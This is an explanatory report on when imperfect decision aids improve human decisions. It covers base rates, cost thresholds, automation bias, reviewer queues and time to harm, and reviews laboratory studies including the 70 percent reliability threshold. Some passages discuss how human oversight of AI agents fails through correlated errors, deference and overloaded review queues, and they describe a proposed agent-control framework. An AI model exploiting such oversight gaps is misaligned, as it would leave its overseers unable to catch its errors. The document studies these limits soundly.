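# Accuracy and speed in human-machine teams: when an imperfect AI aid improves decisions and when people can no longer supervise it

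## How accuracy, the cost of errors and review time set the limits

A decision aid is a system that classifies, warns or recommends while a person keeps the formal decision. Air-defence crews use decision aids to tell missiles from aircraft, radiologists use them to find suspicious areas on a scan, and military staffs use them to draft courses of action, which are proposed plans that assign forces and weapons to a task. The aid is usually right and usually much faster than the person using it. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long asked how often an aid must be right before it improves decisions, and researchers in medicine and computer science have studied the same question using different terms. Speed also matters, because an aid can produce advice so quickly that the person in charge approves it without judging it.

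Much of this is arithmetic, which an invented example can show. A radar post tracks 1,000 contacts an hour, of which 50 are hostile and 950 are harmless. The figures are round so that readers can check each step.

### Errors, loops and habits of trust

An aid can raise a false alarm, which is an alert on something harmless, or miss a real threat. Accuracy, the share of the aid's outputs that are correct, combines both kinds of error, so testers often prefer to report two figures. These are sensitivity, the share of real cases the aid flags, and specificity, the share of harmless cases it does not flag. An operator looking at an alert needs a third figure, the predictive value, which is the chance that the flagged case is real. That chance depends on the base rate, which is how common real cases are among all the cases examined.

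Arrangements for human control differ in what happens when nobody responds. A machine with a human in the loop waits for a person's approval before acting, while one with a human on the loop acts unless a person stops it. American military usage is close to this. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2023) describes in-the-loop weapons as those that engage only targets a human operator has selected, and it includes certain fire-and-forget missiles, which need no further human control once launched. For on-the-loop weapons, the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) requires that operators be able to monitor and halt an engagement. The wording leaves unclear whether an operator who has only two seconds to press a stop button meets that requirement.

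Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's advice, or on its lack of warnings, instead of checking for oneself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how users overlook problems that a system fails to flag and act on its incorrect advice. The first evidence came from settings such as aviation, and the report finds the same bias in people who use AI, including for medical diagnosis. Its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

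Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a machine's advice even when following it would give better results. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, let people choose whether their pay would depend on an algorithm's forecasts or a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. Sunstein and Gaffe (2025), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, also describe a weaker form, in which people prefer a human decision-maker in the abstract, without clear evidence about who does better.

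### What an alert is worth

If the radar post has an aid whose sensitivity and specificity are both 90 percent, the aid flags 45 of the 50 hostile contacts and misses 5. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless contacts and leaves 855 alone. The operator therefore gets 140 alerts in the hour, of which 45, or 32 percent, are real. The same calculation for a worse and a better aid gives the following results.

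| Sensitivity and specificity | Hostile, flagged | Hostile, missed | Harmless, flagged | Alerts per hour | Predictive value of an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 35 | 15 | 285 | 320 | 11% |
| 90% | 45 | 5 | 95 | 140 | 32% |
| 98% | 49 | 1 | 19 | 68 | 72% |

In general, the predictive value equals sensitivity × base rate, divided by the sum of that product and (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate). The second term represents false alerts. Harmless contacts outnumber hostile ones by 19 to 1, so even a small error rate among them produces many false alerts. An aid can therefore classify 90 percent of contacts correctly even when about two in three of its alerts are false.

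When an event is rare, most alarms can be false even if the system is accurate. *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems* (Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba, 1997) shows this for cars. Because collisions are so uncommon, only a small proportion of warnings come before a real one, even from a sensitive system with a low false-alarm rate. The search for terrorists in phone records and location data is an extreme case. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* cites a rough calculation by the security expert Bruce Schneier that such a search would raise tens of millions of false alarms for each real plot it uncovered.

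Contacts that the aid leaves unflagged are rarely hostile. The 70 percent aid leaves 680 contacts unflagged, and only 15 of those, about 2 percent, are hostile. The 98 percent aid leaves 932 unflagged, and one is hostile. Even a poor aid is therefore useful for sorting, since it cuts 1,000 contacts to 320 that deserve a look, and an operator who ignores the rest will seldom be wrong. But an operator influenced by automation bias will not look for the 15 hostile contacts that the 70 percent aid missed.

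Accuracy alone is a bad guide to whether an aid is useful. At this post, an aid that never raised an alert would classify 950 of every 1,000 contacts correctly. It would be 95 percent accurate, better than the 90 percent aid, but would miss every contact that needed an alert. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, describes the same problem in a standard learning program. When all classes but one are rare, the program often assigns every example to the common class, and the result is useless if missing a rare case has serious consequences.

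The base rate also changes. If engineers test the 98 percent aid on a sample in which half the contacts are hostile, 98 percent of its alerts will be correct. At the radar post the figure is 72 percent, and in a quiet week with 5 hostile contacts per 1,000 it drops to 20 percent, even though the aid is the same. Elkan gives a formula for converting an aid's probability estimates from one base rate to another, which assumes that hostile and harmless contacts each look the same as before. An enemy who can make a bomber resemble an airliner has good reason to break that assumption. A military that describes a targeting system as "90 percent accurate" without giving the base rate leaves out the number an operator most needs to judge how likely an alert is to be correct.

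### How sure is sure enough

Whether 32 or 72 percent is good enough depends on what the operator is about to do. Let p be the chance that the contact is hostile. Acting against a harmless contact costs F, the cost of a false alarm, and failing to act against a hostile one costs M, the cost of a miss. If the operator acts, the expected cost of error is (1 − p) × F. If the operator holds back, it is p × M. Acting is cheaper when p × M is larger than (1 − p) × F, and rearranging gives the rule:

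act when p > F / (F + M)

Doctors have had this rule for about fifty years. Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues (2024), in *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making*, credit it to Pauker and Kassirer and write it as 1/(r + 1), where r is the cost of failing to act divided by the cost of acting wrongly. Both costs are differences between the results of acting and not acting. M is how much worse things go if the operator leaves a hostile contact alone than if the operator deals with it, and F is how much worse they go if the operator acts against a harmless contact than if the operator leaves it alone. Elkan shows how easily people get these differences wrong, using the cost table of a German credit dataset. The table assigned a cost to refusing a good customer and none to refusing a bad one, although either refusal leaves the bank with the same amount of cash.

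The threshold differs between two actions at the radar post. The first is jamming the radio link of a suspected drone. A wasted burst of jamming is a nuisance, but a drone that gets through may kill people. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or 9 percent. The second action is firing a missile at a contact that may be an airliner. If a false alarm is ten times as bad as a miss in this case, the threshold is 10/11, or 91 percent.

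The probability needed to justify acting varies widely in medicine too. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* contrasts malaria, which a doctor may treat even when it is not very probable, with a suspicious lung lesion, where the doctor wants to be nearly certain before giving chemotherapy. Sometimes the right decision is to act on the less likely possibility. In Elkan's example, a bank declines a large card payment even though it is most likely legitimate.

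Whether an aid is accurate enough depends on what its alerts are used for. Alerts from the least accurate aid in the table, at 70 percent, are real 11 percent of the time, which is just above the threshold for jamming. Alerts from the most accurate, at 98 percent, are real 72 percent of the time, which is still far below the threshold for firing. One estimate from laboratory work is that aids right less than about 70 percent of the time may not be worth using, but any such figure depends on the cost of errors and the base rates in the tasks studied.

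It is hard to say how bad each kind of error is, and a commander may reasonably refuse to put a price on an airliner. Nixon and colleagues suggest starting from the probability, p, and asking how many times as bad as a false alarm a miss must be to justify acting. The critical ratio is (1 − p)/p. In their example, a woman has bacteria in her urine, no symptoms, and a 6 percent chance of developing any. Antibiotics make sense only if failing to treat is at least 16 times as bad as treating unnecessarily, and they judge that it is not. At the radar post, an 11 percent alert justifies action only if a miss is more than 8 times as bad as a false alarm, and a 32 percent alert only if it is more than about twice as bad. A 72 percent alert justifies action unless a false alarm is more than 2.6 times as bad as a miss. Most people would readily judge a false alarm to be worse than that if the contact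 might have 200 passengers on board.

### What a second look adds

The usual remedy is to have a person check the alerts. Suppose the operator, working from other evidence, has a sensitivity and specificity of 90 percent. Suppose also that, among hostile contacts and among harmless ones, the operator is no more likely to err when the aid has erred than when it has not. The 98 percent aid passes on 49 hostile and 19 harmless contacts. On average, the operator confirms 44.1 of the hostile contacts and 1.9 of the harmless ones, so a confirmed alert is real 96 percent of the time. With the 90 percent aid, the operator confirms an average of 40.5 hostile contacts and 9.5 harmless ones, so a confirmed alert is real 81 percent of the time.

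A confirmation is nine times as likely for a hostile contact as for a harmless one (0.9 against 0.1), so it multiplies the odds that the contact is hostile by nine. For alerts from the 98 percent aid, those odds start at 2.6 to 1 and rise to 23 to 1. For alerts from the 90 percent aid, they start at about 0.5 to 1 and reach only 4.3 to 1. The check is equally good in both cases, but a smaller share of the 90 percent aid's alerts is correct before the check.

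Only the 98 percent aid combined with an operator's check exceeds the 91 percent probability needed to fire. Neither the aid nor the operator would reach it alone, and the operator's unaided alarms would be right only 32 percent of the time. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar medical case, in which a disease is so rare that neither the doctor's evidence nor the machine's is ever enough alone to justify treatment. This is the best argument for pairing people with machines, but it depends on the two having different evidence.

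When checking, the operator will also reject some real threats. The next table adds up the errors expected in an hour, counting each less serious error as 1 and each more serious one as 10.

| Policy | Jamming a drone (a miss costs 10) | Firing a missile (a false alarm costs 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Never act | 500 | 50 |
| Act on every alert, 70% aid | 435 | 2,865 |
| Act on every alert, 90% aid | 145 | 955 |
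| Act on every alert, 98% aid | 29 | 191 |
| Act on confirmed alerts, 70% aid | 214 | 304 |
| Act on confirmed alerts, 90% aid | 105 | 105 |
| Act on confirmed alerts, 98% aid | 61 | 25 |

For firing, the operator's check helps with every aid, but the post does better than it would by never firing only if it has the best aid. For jamming, the check helps with the two weaker aids but makes the post less safe with the best one, the 98 percent aid. When the operator rejects an alert from that aid, the contact is still hostile 22 percent of the time, and jamming is the better choice whenever that chance is above 9 percent.

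The 25 in the bottom row is not very reassuring, because it includes nearly two wrongful launches an hour, and a ratio of ten is surely too low for an airliner. At a hundred to one, the threshold is 99 percent, and the post would need a second independent check to reach it.

### How the gain disappears

Independence is a strong assumption because the operator and the aid often rely on the same radar return and the same missing transponder signal. An airliner with a broken transponder will fool both. In the extreme case, the operator uses only information the aid has already used, and the two always agree. The operator's confirmation then adds no information, and the chance of a real threat stays at 72 percent. An operator who believes the two opinions are independent will put the chance at 96 percent and fire.

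Amin and colleagues call this mistake of counting shared evidence twice "correlation neglect". Their model includes a coefficient for how much of the machine's information the person already has. When this overlap is small, advice helps even people who make the mistake. When it is moderate, a weak aid makes their decisions worse, and only a much stronger one makes up for the double counting. When it is large, it is always better to let either the person or the machine decide alone. They also find that the overlap stays roughly constant as the machine improves, provided the machine draws on a fixed pool of sources, so a more accurate aid does not by itself solve the problem. These results are theoretical and assume that people's habits stay fixed. Operators who learned how much evidence they share with the aid would do better than the model predicts.

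The available measurements suggest that the errors of people and AI are rarely independent. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) compared the errors people and language models made in predicting future events and the results of social-science studies. The errors were positively correlated on both tasks, quite strongly for future events. The researchers then tried to remove the correlation by prompting the models to be contrarian, to correct for human mistakes or to attend to different information. The correlation turned negative in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task.

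*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions of the kind that people overseeing AI have to answer, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe or whether a statement is factually right. Answers were scored against expert reference answers or a curated key. Committees of three raters working without help were right on 62.5 percent of the questions, and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3 percent. The committees were right on about 76 percent of the questions Sonnet got right, but on only 36.7 percent of those it got wrong. The questions the machine gets wrong tend to be hard for people too, so a reviewer's average accuracy overstates the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer will catch.

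Deferring to the model lowers raters' accuracy on its errors further. In a second condition, the raters saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale, in random order and without the model's ranking. Their accuracy on the questions Sonnet had got wrong fell from 36.7 to 20.6 percent, while their accuracy on those it had got right rose by 7.3 points. Overall accuracy went from 62.5 to 61.7 percent, so a manager watching only that figure would have missed the drop. A different kind of help, from Google's Gemini, raised overall accuracy by two points, but accuracy on the model's errors fell from 36.2 to 21.8 percent. On detailed plans that were unsafe, raters with either kind of help did worse than raters with none. Shi and colleagues warn that these comparisons between conditions do not establish cause, but the drop on the model's errors is large with both kinds of help.

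People can also stop checking as they get used to an aid. In *Adapting to Imperfect Automation*, Schuler and Yang had 41 students keep a drifting circle centred with a joystick while an aid warned of human figures in photographs. Each trial lasted ten seconds, and looking at the photographs meant leaving the joystick task. Over 100 trials the aid gave 21 correct alerts and 9 false alarms, missed a figure 11 times and was correctly silent 59 times, so 70 percent of its alerts were real. The students acted on 29 percent of alerts without looking at the photographs in the first quarter of the session, and on 54 percent in the last. By the end, roughly fifteen students obeyed almost every alert without looking, and about as many hardly ever did. Scores on the detection task stayed flat while scores on the joystick task improved, so the behaviour looks fairly sensible, because the students gave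 their attention to the task where it earned points. It would be a poor strategy for a supervisor whose purpose is to catch the aid's mistakes.

If the operator approves even 15 percent of the 98 percent aid's alerts without checking them, and checks the rest properly, the predictive value of an approved alert falls from 96 to 91 percent, which removes the margin over the threshold for firing. If the operator approves half without checking, the predictive value falls to 82 percent.

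Too many false alarms can push operators the other way, so that they begin to ignore the aid. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes this "cry-wolf" effect and notes that a low base rate makes it worse. It also cites Sorkin and Woods (1985), who showed that a person with an aid may outperform a person without one only when the aid's false alarm rate is fairly low. In the radar example, this lost attention would appear as a fall in the operator's own sensitivity, and the operator would start to miss hostile contacts that the aid had correctly flagged.

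### What one operator can get through

So far the operator has had unlimited time. Review time is the time a person needs to check one output against evidence other than the output itself. Throughput is the number of cases completed per unit of time. At one minute per review, an operator's throughput is 60 alerts an hour.

*Flow-by-Flow* (2026) states the constraint as an inequality: V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the time to review one properly and C is the reviewer time available. If V × L exceeds C, some outputs go unreviewed or each gets a less thorough review, and either way the chance of catching an error falls. Even the 98 percent aid produces too many alerts for one operator, who can cover 88 percent of its 68 alerts an hour. Coverage falls to 43 percent for the 90 percent aid, which produces 140 alerts an hour, and to 19 percent for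 the 70 percent aid. Most of the extra alerts from the less accurate aids are false, so lower accuracy adds to the operator's workload.

Staying under 60 is not enough either. Alerts do not arrive at neat intervals. They bunch, and the minutes an operator spends idle before a bunch are of no use once it arrives. The simplest model of this is a queue with one server, random arrivals and review times that vary randomly around an average, here of one minute. The mean delay, from the arrival of an alert to the end of its review, is then

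1 / (reviews possible per hour − alerts arriving per hour), in hours.

At 50 alerts an hour, the formula gives 1/10 of an hour, or six minutes, of which five are waiting. At 59 alerts it gives a full hour, so 18 percent more work makes the delay ten times as long. At 68 alerts the formula no longer applies, because alerts arrive faster than they can be reviewed. The backlog then grows without limit, by an average of 8 alerts an hour. By the end of an eight-hour watch, about 64 alerts are waiting, and the newest will wait about an hour.

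The wait for a review depends on how much review times vary as well as on their average. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) uses the general formula for a single reviewer, in which the mean wait before a review starts is a congestion factor times a variability factor times the average review time. If every review takes exactly a minute, the variability factor halves, and the wait at 50 alerts an hour falls from five minutes to two and a half. If instead 95 percent of alerts take half a minute and the other 5 percent take ten and a half, the average is still one minute, but the wait rises to about 14 minutes. An aid that speeds up the easy cases but leaves an occasional very slow one can therefore lengthen the queue while reducing the average review time, an effect the paper calls the variance wedge. The wait is longer still when alerts bunch together more than chance would produce,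 as aircraft in a raid do.

Adding a second operator to the same queue cuts the average wait to about half a minute at 68 alerts an hour. The 90 percent aid would need at least three operators and the 70 percent aid at least six, mostly to dismiss false alarms.

A post that cannot get more people can shorten each review. To keep up, a lone operator has 53 seconds per alert at 68 alerts an hour, 26 seconds at 140 and 11 seconds at 320. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, longer reviews reduce the chance of overlooking an error, steeply at first and then less, down to a floor that extra time cannot lower. Each minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so as the queue builds, a rational reviewer in the model checks fewer drafts, letting the low and medium risks pass unread, and spends less time on many of those still checked. Bartolucci and Vivo did not observe reviewers doing this. If the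 result holds at the radar post, the 90 percent accuracy credited to the human check applies only in quiet hours and falls during an attack, when the post most needs it.

### When the review comes too late

Time to harm is the time between a machine's error and its first irreversible consequence. Supervision fails when detecting the error, deciding what to do and acting on the decision together take longer than that. Detection includes the time an alert spends in the queue, and acting includes the time an order takes to reach the weapon. *SARC* (2026), a proposed framework for controlling AI agents, applies the same test to software, where human review is too slow once the expected wait exceeds the time in which an action can still be undone.

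The average delay can pass this test even when many individual alerts fail it. Suppose the post works with a human on the loop, and the battery fires ten minutes after an alert unless the operator intervenes. At 50 alerts an hour the mean delay is six minutes, but in this kind of queue about 19 percent of alerts take longer than ten minutes to clear, so the battery fires before their review is finished. At 59 alerts an hour the share rises to 85 percent. To supervise nearly every engagement, the post has to plan around the longest delays.

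If the operator responds too late, a system with a human on the loop carries out a wrong engagement, while one with a human in the loop leaves a hostile contact unopposed. *SARC* requires that an action be refused if nobody answers in time. In its worked example, a purchase order of €50,000 or more waits up to ten minutes for a manager and then lapses. That default is sensible for purchase orders, but for weapons it is better to choose the default by comparing the cost threshold with the chance that an unreviewed alert is real. An alert from the 98 percent aid is real 72 percent of the time. That is far above the 9 percent needed for jamming, so a post that runs out of time should jam, but it is below the 91 percent needed for firing, so the post should hold its fire.

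Adding operators shortens the queue but doesn't make each review faster. If a check takes a minute and the harm comes in twenty seconds, fifty operators can't prevent it any better than one can. A machine-speed loop is a cycle of sensing, deciding and acting that finishes before a person can detect an error and intervene. People can influence the outcome of such a loop only beforehand, by choosing the threshold, the default and the conditions under which the machine may run.

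## Laboratory tests of imperfect aids and the 70 percent threshold

The radar example assumed that the operator checks alerts with a fixed accuracy. Laboratory experiments measure how people actually use an aid they know to be imperfect. Typically, experimenters compare the scores of a group that does a task alone with those of a group that has an aid with a set error rate. Most participants are students, and they often have only seconds for each decision.

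The best-known result of this work is that people are likely to do worse with an aid that is right less than about 70 percent of the time than with no aid at all. The human-factors researchers Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon reached this conclusion by pooling earlier experiments in *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (2007). Researchers still rely on the figure. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* (2025), Zhang, Zhou and colleagues give the critical range as 70 to 75 percent.

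### How Wickens and Dixon arrived at 70 percent

The synthesis contains 35 comparisons of performance with and without an aid. They come from 20 studies by the usual count, although Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012), in *Separation Management*, count 16. Wickens and Dixon accepted a study only if participants could see all the raw data the aid used and knew, from training or instructions, that the aid made mistakes. The study also had to include a condition without an aid and report enough detail to calculate the aid's reliability, which in this literature means its accuracy.

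Each comparison scored 1 if people did significantly better with the aid, −1 if significantly worse, and 0 if the difference was not statistically significant. A few scored 2 or −2 because the study tested several aids and one was significantly better or worse than another that already differed from no aid. Wickens and Dixon fitted a straight line predicting the 35 scores from the aid's reliability. The line rises with reliability and crosses zero at 70 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 63 to 77 percent).

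This scoring is crude because a tiny benefit in a large study can count as much as a huge benefit in a small one, and a large but uncertain effect counts for nothing. Rein and colleagues, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis using effect sizes, meaning the difference between aided and unaided performance in standard deviations. They dropped seven studies, mostly because those studies did not compare a specific aid with no aid, and added three others. Their 34 comparisons from 12 studies gave a crossover of 65 percent, close to the original. But the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation in how much an aid helped.

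Wickens and Colcombe, in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, put the threshold at around 75 percent, or a d′ of 1.35. They cite the 2007 synthesis and one other study, so their estimate is hardly independent, and it falls inside the original interval.

The measure d′ (pronounced "d prime") describes how well a person or machine can tell two kinds of case apart. Suppose the radar evidence about each contact boils down to one number, which is usually higher for hostile contacts. The values for harmless contacts form one bell curve and those for hostile contacts form another, with the same spread. The distance between the two peaks, in standard deviations, is d′. It can be calculated from the hit rate, which is another name for sensitivity, and the false-alarm rate, which is 1 minus specificity:

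d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50 percent becomes 0 and 84 percent becomes about 1. Guessing gives a d′ of 0. An aid that is equally accurate on both kinds of case has a d′ of 1.35 at 75 percent accuracy, 2.56 at 90 percent and about 3 at 93 percent.

Unlike accuracy, d′ stays the same when engineers change how readily an aid raises alerts. The 90 percent aid at the radar post has a d′ of 2.56. If engineers lower the alert threshold until it flags 98 percent of hostile contacts, it will also flag about 31 percent of harmless ones. Because nearly all contacts are harmless, its accuracy at the post falls from 90 to 71 percent, almost to the supposed limit of usefulness, even though it can tell hostile from harmless contacts as well as before.

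### A 60 percent monitor in a drone simulator

One experiment behind the worry about poor aids used simulated drone flights. In *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, Wickens, Dixon and colleagues (2005) asked 39 student pilots to fly a drone to a series of targets and report what they saw there. On the way, the pilots searched a camera image for small camouflaged objects and watched a set of gauges for system failures. Each of the ten failures lasted 30 seconds, after which a loud alarm sounded if the pilot had missed it.

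One group of pilots watched the gauges unaided. A second had a monitor that sounded an alert at every failure and gave no false alarms. The other two groups had monitors that the experimenters called 60 percent reliable. One made three false alarms and one miss, and the other made three misses and one false alarm. These pilots knew which type of error would be more common, but not how often the monitor would be wrong.

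| Monitor | Failures detected when busy | Response time when busy | Response time when not busy | Share of gaze on the gauges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 11.5 s | 7.2 s | 13.0% |
| Always right | 100% | 4.8 s | 2.2 s | 5.7% |
| 60%, mostly false alarms | 42% | 23.3 s | 3.0 s | 11.3% |
| 60%, mostly misses | 58% | 14.8 s | 3.4 s | 18.6% |

When the pilots were busy inspecting a target, those with either of the 60 percent reliable monitors noticed far fewer failures than those with no monitor. When they were only flying and scanning, every group caught every failure, and even the unreliable monitors cut response time by more than half. The exact percentages are uncertain because each pilot had only ten failures to catch and the four groups were small, but the differences under high workload are large.

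The "60 percent" figure compares four errors with ten events and leaves out the long stretches when the monitor was correctly silent. The same monitor would look almost perfect if its accuracy were calculated over every second of the flight.

### False alarms and misses

Compliance means dropping other work to respond when the aid raises an alert. Reliance means assuming that all is well when the aid is silent and attending to something else. False alarms should make people slower to comply, and misses should make them less willing to rely on the aid's silence.

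The pilots' eye movements mostly fit this account. When busy, pilots with the monitor prone to false alarms took 16 seconds after an alert to look at the gauges, against 4.5 seconds for those with the perfect monitor. They also took about seven seconds longer to check the gauges before responding. Pilots with the monitor prone to misses looked within four seconds, so they believed its alerts. But they spent more time watching the gauges than pilots who had no monitor at all, even though the monitor was supposed to save them attention. They also found fewer camouflaged objects, 61 percent against 89 percent, although the differences between groups on this task were only marginally significant.

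False alarms appear to damage reliance too. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), 32 students kept a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. Half of the 80 trials contained a failure. One aid caught all 40 failures but also raised false alarms on 32 of the other 40 trials. Another caught only 8 failures but never raised a false alarm. Both were right on 60 percent of trials. Students' d′ for detecting failures was 3.03 with no aid, 2.61 with the aid that missed failures, and 2.04 with the aid that raised false alarms. Only the students whose aid raised false alarms did significantly worse than those with no aid.

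The aid prone to false alarms never missed a failure, so students who had it didn't need to check the gauge while it was silent. Yet they tracked the target badly even before any alert sounded, which suggests that they were checking anyway. They had come to distrust the aid generally, but they still believed some of its false alarms, reporting a failure on about a third of them.

Wickens and Colcombe found evidence against designing aids to stay quiet unless they are sure. They tested a cockpit display that warned student pilots of approaching aircraft and was right 75 percent of the time. When they changed its setting from equal numbers of false alarms and misses to four false alarms for every miss, the pilots became slower to comply, but they detected conflicts more accurately and flew better. The joystick experiment may have pointed the other way because only 56 percent of its alerts were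 real, compared with 72 percent in the cockpit experiment after the change. If so, people can tolerate quite a lot of false alarms as long as a clear majority of alerts are real.

### Good aids that people use badly

Most people get much less from a good aid than they could. In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) showed participants speckled images and asked whether each had more orange or more blue dots. The task was hard because the split was only 52 to 48. Without help, participants called 82 percent of the orange images and 14 percent of the blue images orange, which is a d′ of about 2. They then worked with an aid that had a d′ of 3, which they were told was right 93 percent of the time.

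If a person and an aid have independent evidence and weigh it in the best possible way, their combined sensitivity is

d′(team) = √(d′(person)² + d′(aid)²)

With values of 2 and 3, this gives 3.6, or about 96 percent accuracy. The participants reached about 2.5, or roughly 90 percent. That was better than the 84 percent they scored alone, but they would have scored 93 percent by copying the aid's answer every time.

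Bartlett and McCarley ran the experiment three times with different people. In two versions the aid showed a number indicating how strong its evidence was, and in one it gave only its answer. One version awarded points for correct answers. In every version participants saw after each trial whether they had been right. The results differed little between versions. The aid raised d′ by about half a unit each time, and the teams fell about a full unit short of the best combination. Participants leaned towards the aid's answer, but less than its record justified. *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, a conference abstract on the same kind of task, reports that people combined their judgements with an aid's less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs.

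Part of the reason may be that people expect machines to be perfect and judge each error harshly. Zhang and colleagues review several experiments in which participants underestimated how reliable an imperfect aid was. They also describe work by Rieger and Manzey in which advice offset some of the harm from time pressure, but the person and the aid together still did worse than the aid alone.

Reading advice also takes time. In Zhang and colleagues' first experiment, students had two seconds to sort shapes, either alone or with aids that were right 82 or 50 percent of the time. They answered no faster with the 82 percent aid than alone, and more slowly with the 50 percent aid. The researchers excluded four of the 36 students for missorting more than half of the difficult shapes on which the 82 percent aid was wrong. This is a reasonable way to remove people who were not trying, but it may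 also have removed the people most prone to automation bias.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), the largest review of this question, covers early AI systems. It collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Wickens and Dixon had asked only whether people do better with an aid than without one, and by that test most of these systems were worth having.

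When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI alone outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI by 0.54 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team, both using an AI that was 73 percent accurate. People identifying birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was four points less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust their own judgement, although the experiments do not test this directly.

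AI has improved a great deal since mid-2023, so if the pattern holds, giving a person the final say now lowers the score on more tasks. But the pattern may partly reflect how researchers designed the experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten had any condition in which participants learned whether their answers were right. The typical experiment had 30 trials, no practice and no feedback, which gives people little chance to learn when to trust the AI.

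When participants had both feedback and explanations of the AI's answers, human-AI teams tended to outperform the better of the human or the AI alone, by 0.30 standard deviations, though the interval around that estimate includes zero. With explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better of the two by 0.31 standard deviations. Berger and colleagues point out that these comparisons are between different studies, none of which varied feedback experimentally. Bartlett and McCarley's participants had feedback on every trial and still did worse than the aid, so feedback is probably not enough by itself.

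Theory also suggests that people will eventually make worse decisions with a good machine than it would make alone. In Amin and colleagues' model, this happens to a person who counts shared evidence twice once the machine is good enough, although when the evidence overlaps only moderately, the machine must be clearly better than the person. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) gives a formula that also includes how much weight the person puts on the machine's evidence. With an overlap of 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1 and full weight on the machine, the machine should decide alone once its evidence is about 16 percent more precise than the person's. With half weight, the figure is about 12 percent. Amin and colleagues note that training people to notice which evidence they share with the machine would raise these limits. An interface that separates new information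 from old would also raise them.

### When the aid is almost always right

People tend to distrust a mediocre aid too much and an excellent one too little. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reviews evidence that both experts and novices monitor highly reliable systems less well. In one experiment it describes, people caught more of a system's failures when the system failed more often, but still fewer than people doing the job by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours of use tend to underestimate the chance of an error.

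Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) describes a flight-simulator experiment by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Volunteers who had only the flight instruments missed 3 percent of the events tested. Volunteers with a computer aid missed far more when the computer failed to mention an event, and did worse still when it gave wrong information, although they had accurate instruments in front of them throughout. Rein and colleagues list the aid as 88 percent reliable and estimate its overall effect on performance at about zero. That average can include a large loss in the cases where the person was supposed to be the backup.

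The more of the job a machine does, the better people perform while it works and the worse they perform when it first fails. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this to felling trees, since a taller tree falls harder. A system that highlights relevant information does little of the job, one that recommends an action does more, and one that acts by itself does the most.

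Wickens describes an experiment in which people steered a simulated robotic arm past obstacles. Some steered by hand, some followed a guidance line on the screen, and some supervised an autopilot that followed the line for them. After several hours of practice and six trials in which everything worked, the system received wrong coordinates and sent the arm towards a table. The experimenters had disabled the warning that the arm was getting close to an obstacle, so participants had to notice the problem by watching the arm. The people with the autopilot had been the fastest and most accurate until then, but they did the worst when the coordinates were wrong. Those with only the guidance line did only slightly worse than those steering by hand.

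Showing people the data behind a recommendation can limit the drop in performance when the recommendation is wrong. In another experiment, 48 people with air traffic control experience used a tool that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, it recommended a manoeuvre that would have put an aircraft in the path of a third one. Half the participants had an extra display showing the aircraft's altitudes, and the first bad recommendation reduced their performance much less. The display also helped slightly when the tool was right.

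A sudden failure is fairly easy to notice, but a slow decline may not be. In *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people inspecting phone screens for scratches with an aid that was right 75 or 90 percent of the time during training. The aid's reliability then stayed the same or dropped by 5 or 10 points without warning, and participants pressed a button if they thought it had got worse. After 100 trials, participants had an even chance of reporting a decline if the 75 percent aid had dropped by 2.5 points or the 90 percent aid by 4.6 points. Yet a 4.6-point drop increases the 90 percent aid's errors by nearly half, while a 2.5-point drop increases the 75 percent aid's errors by only a tenth.

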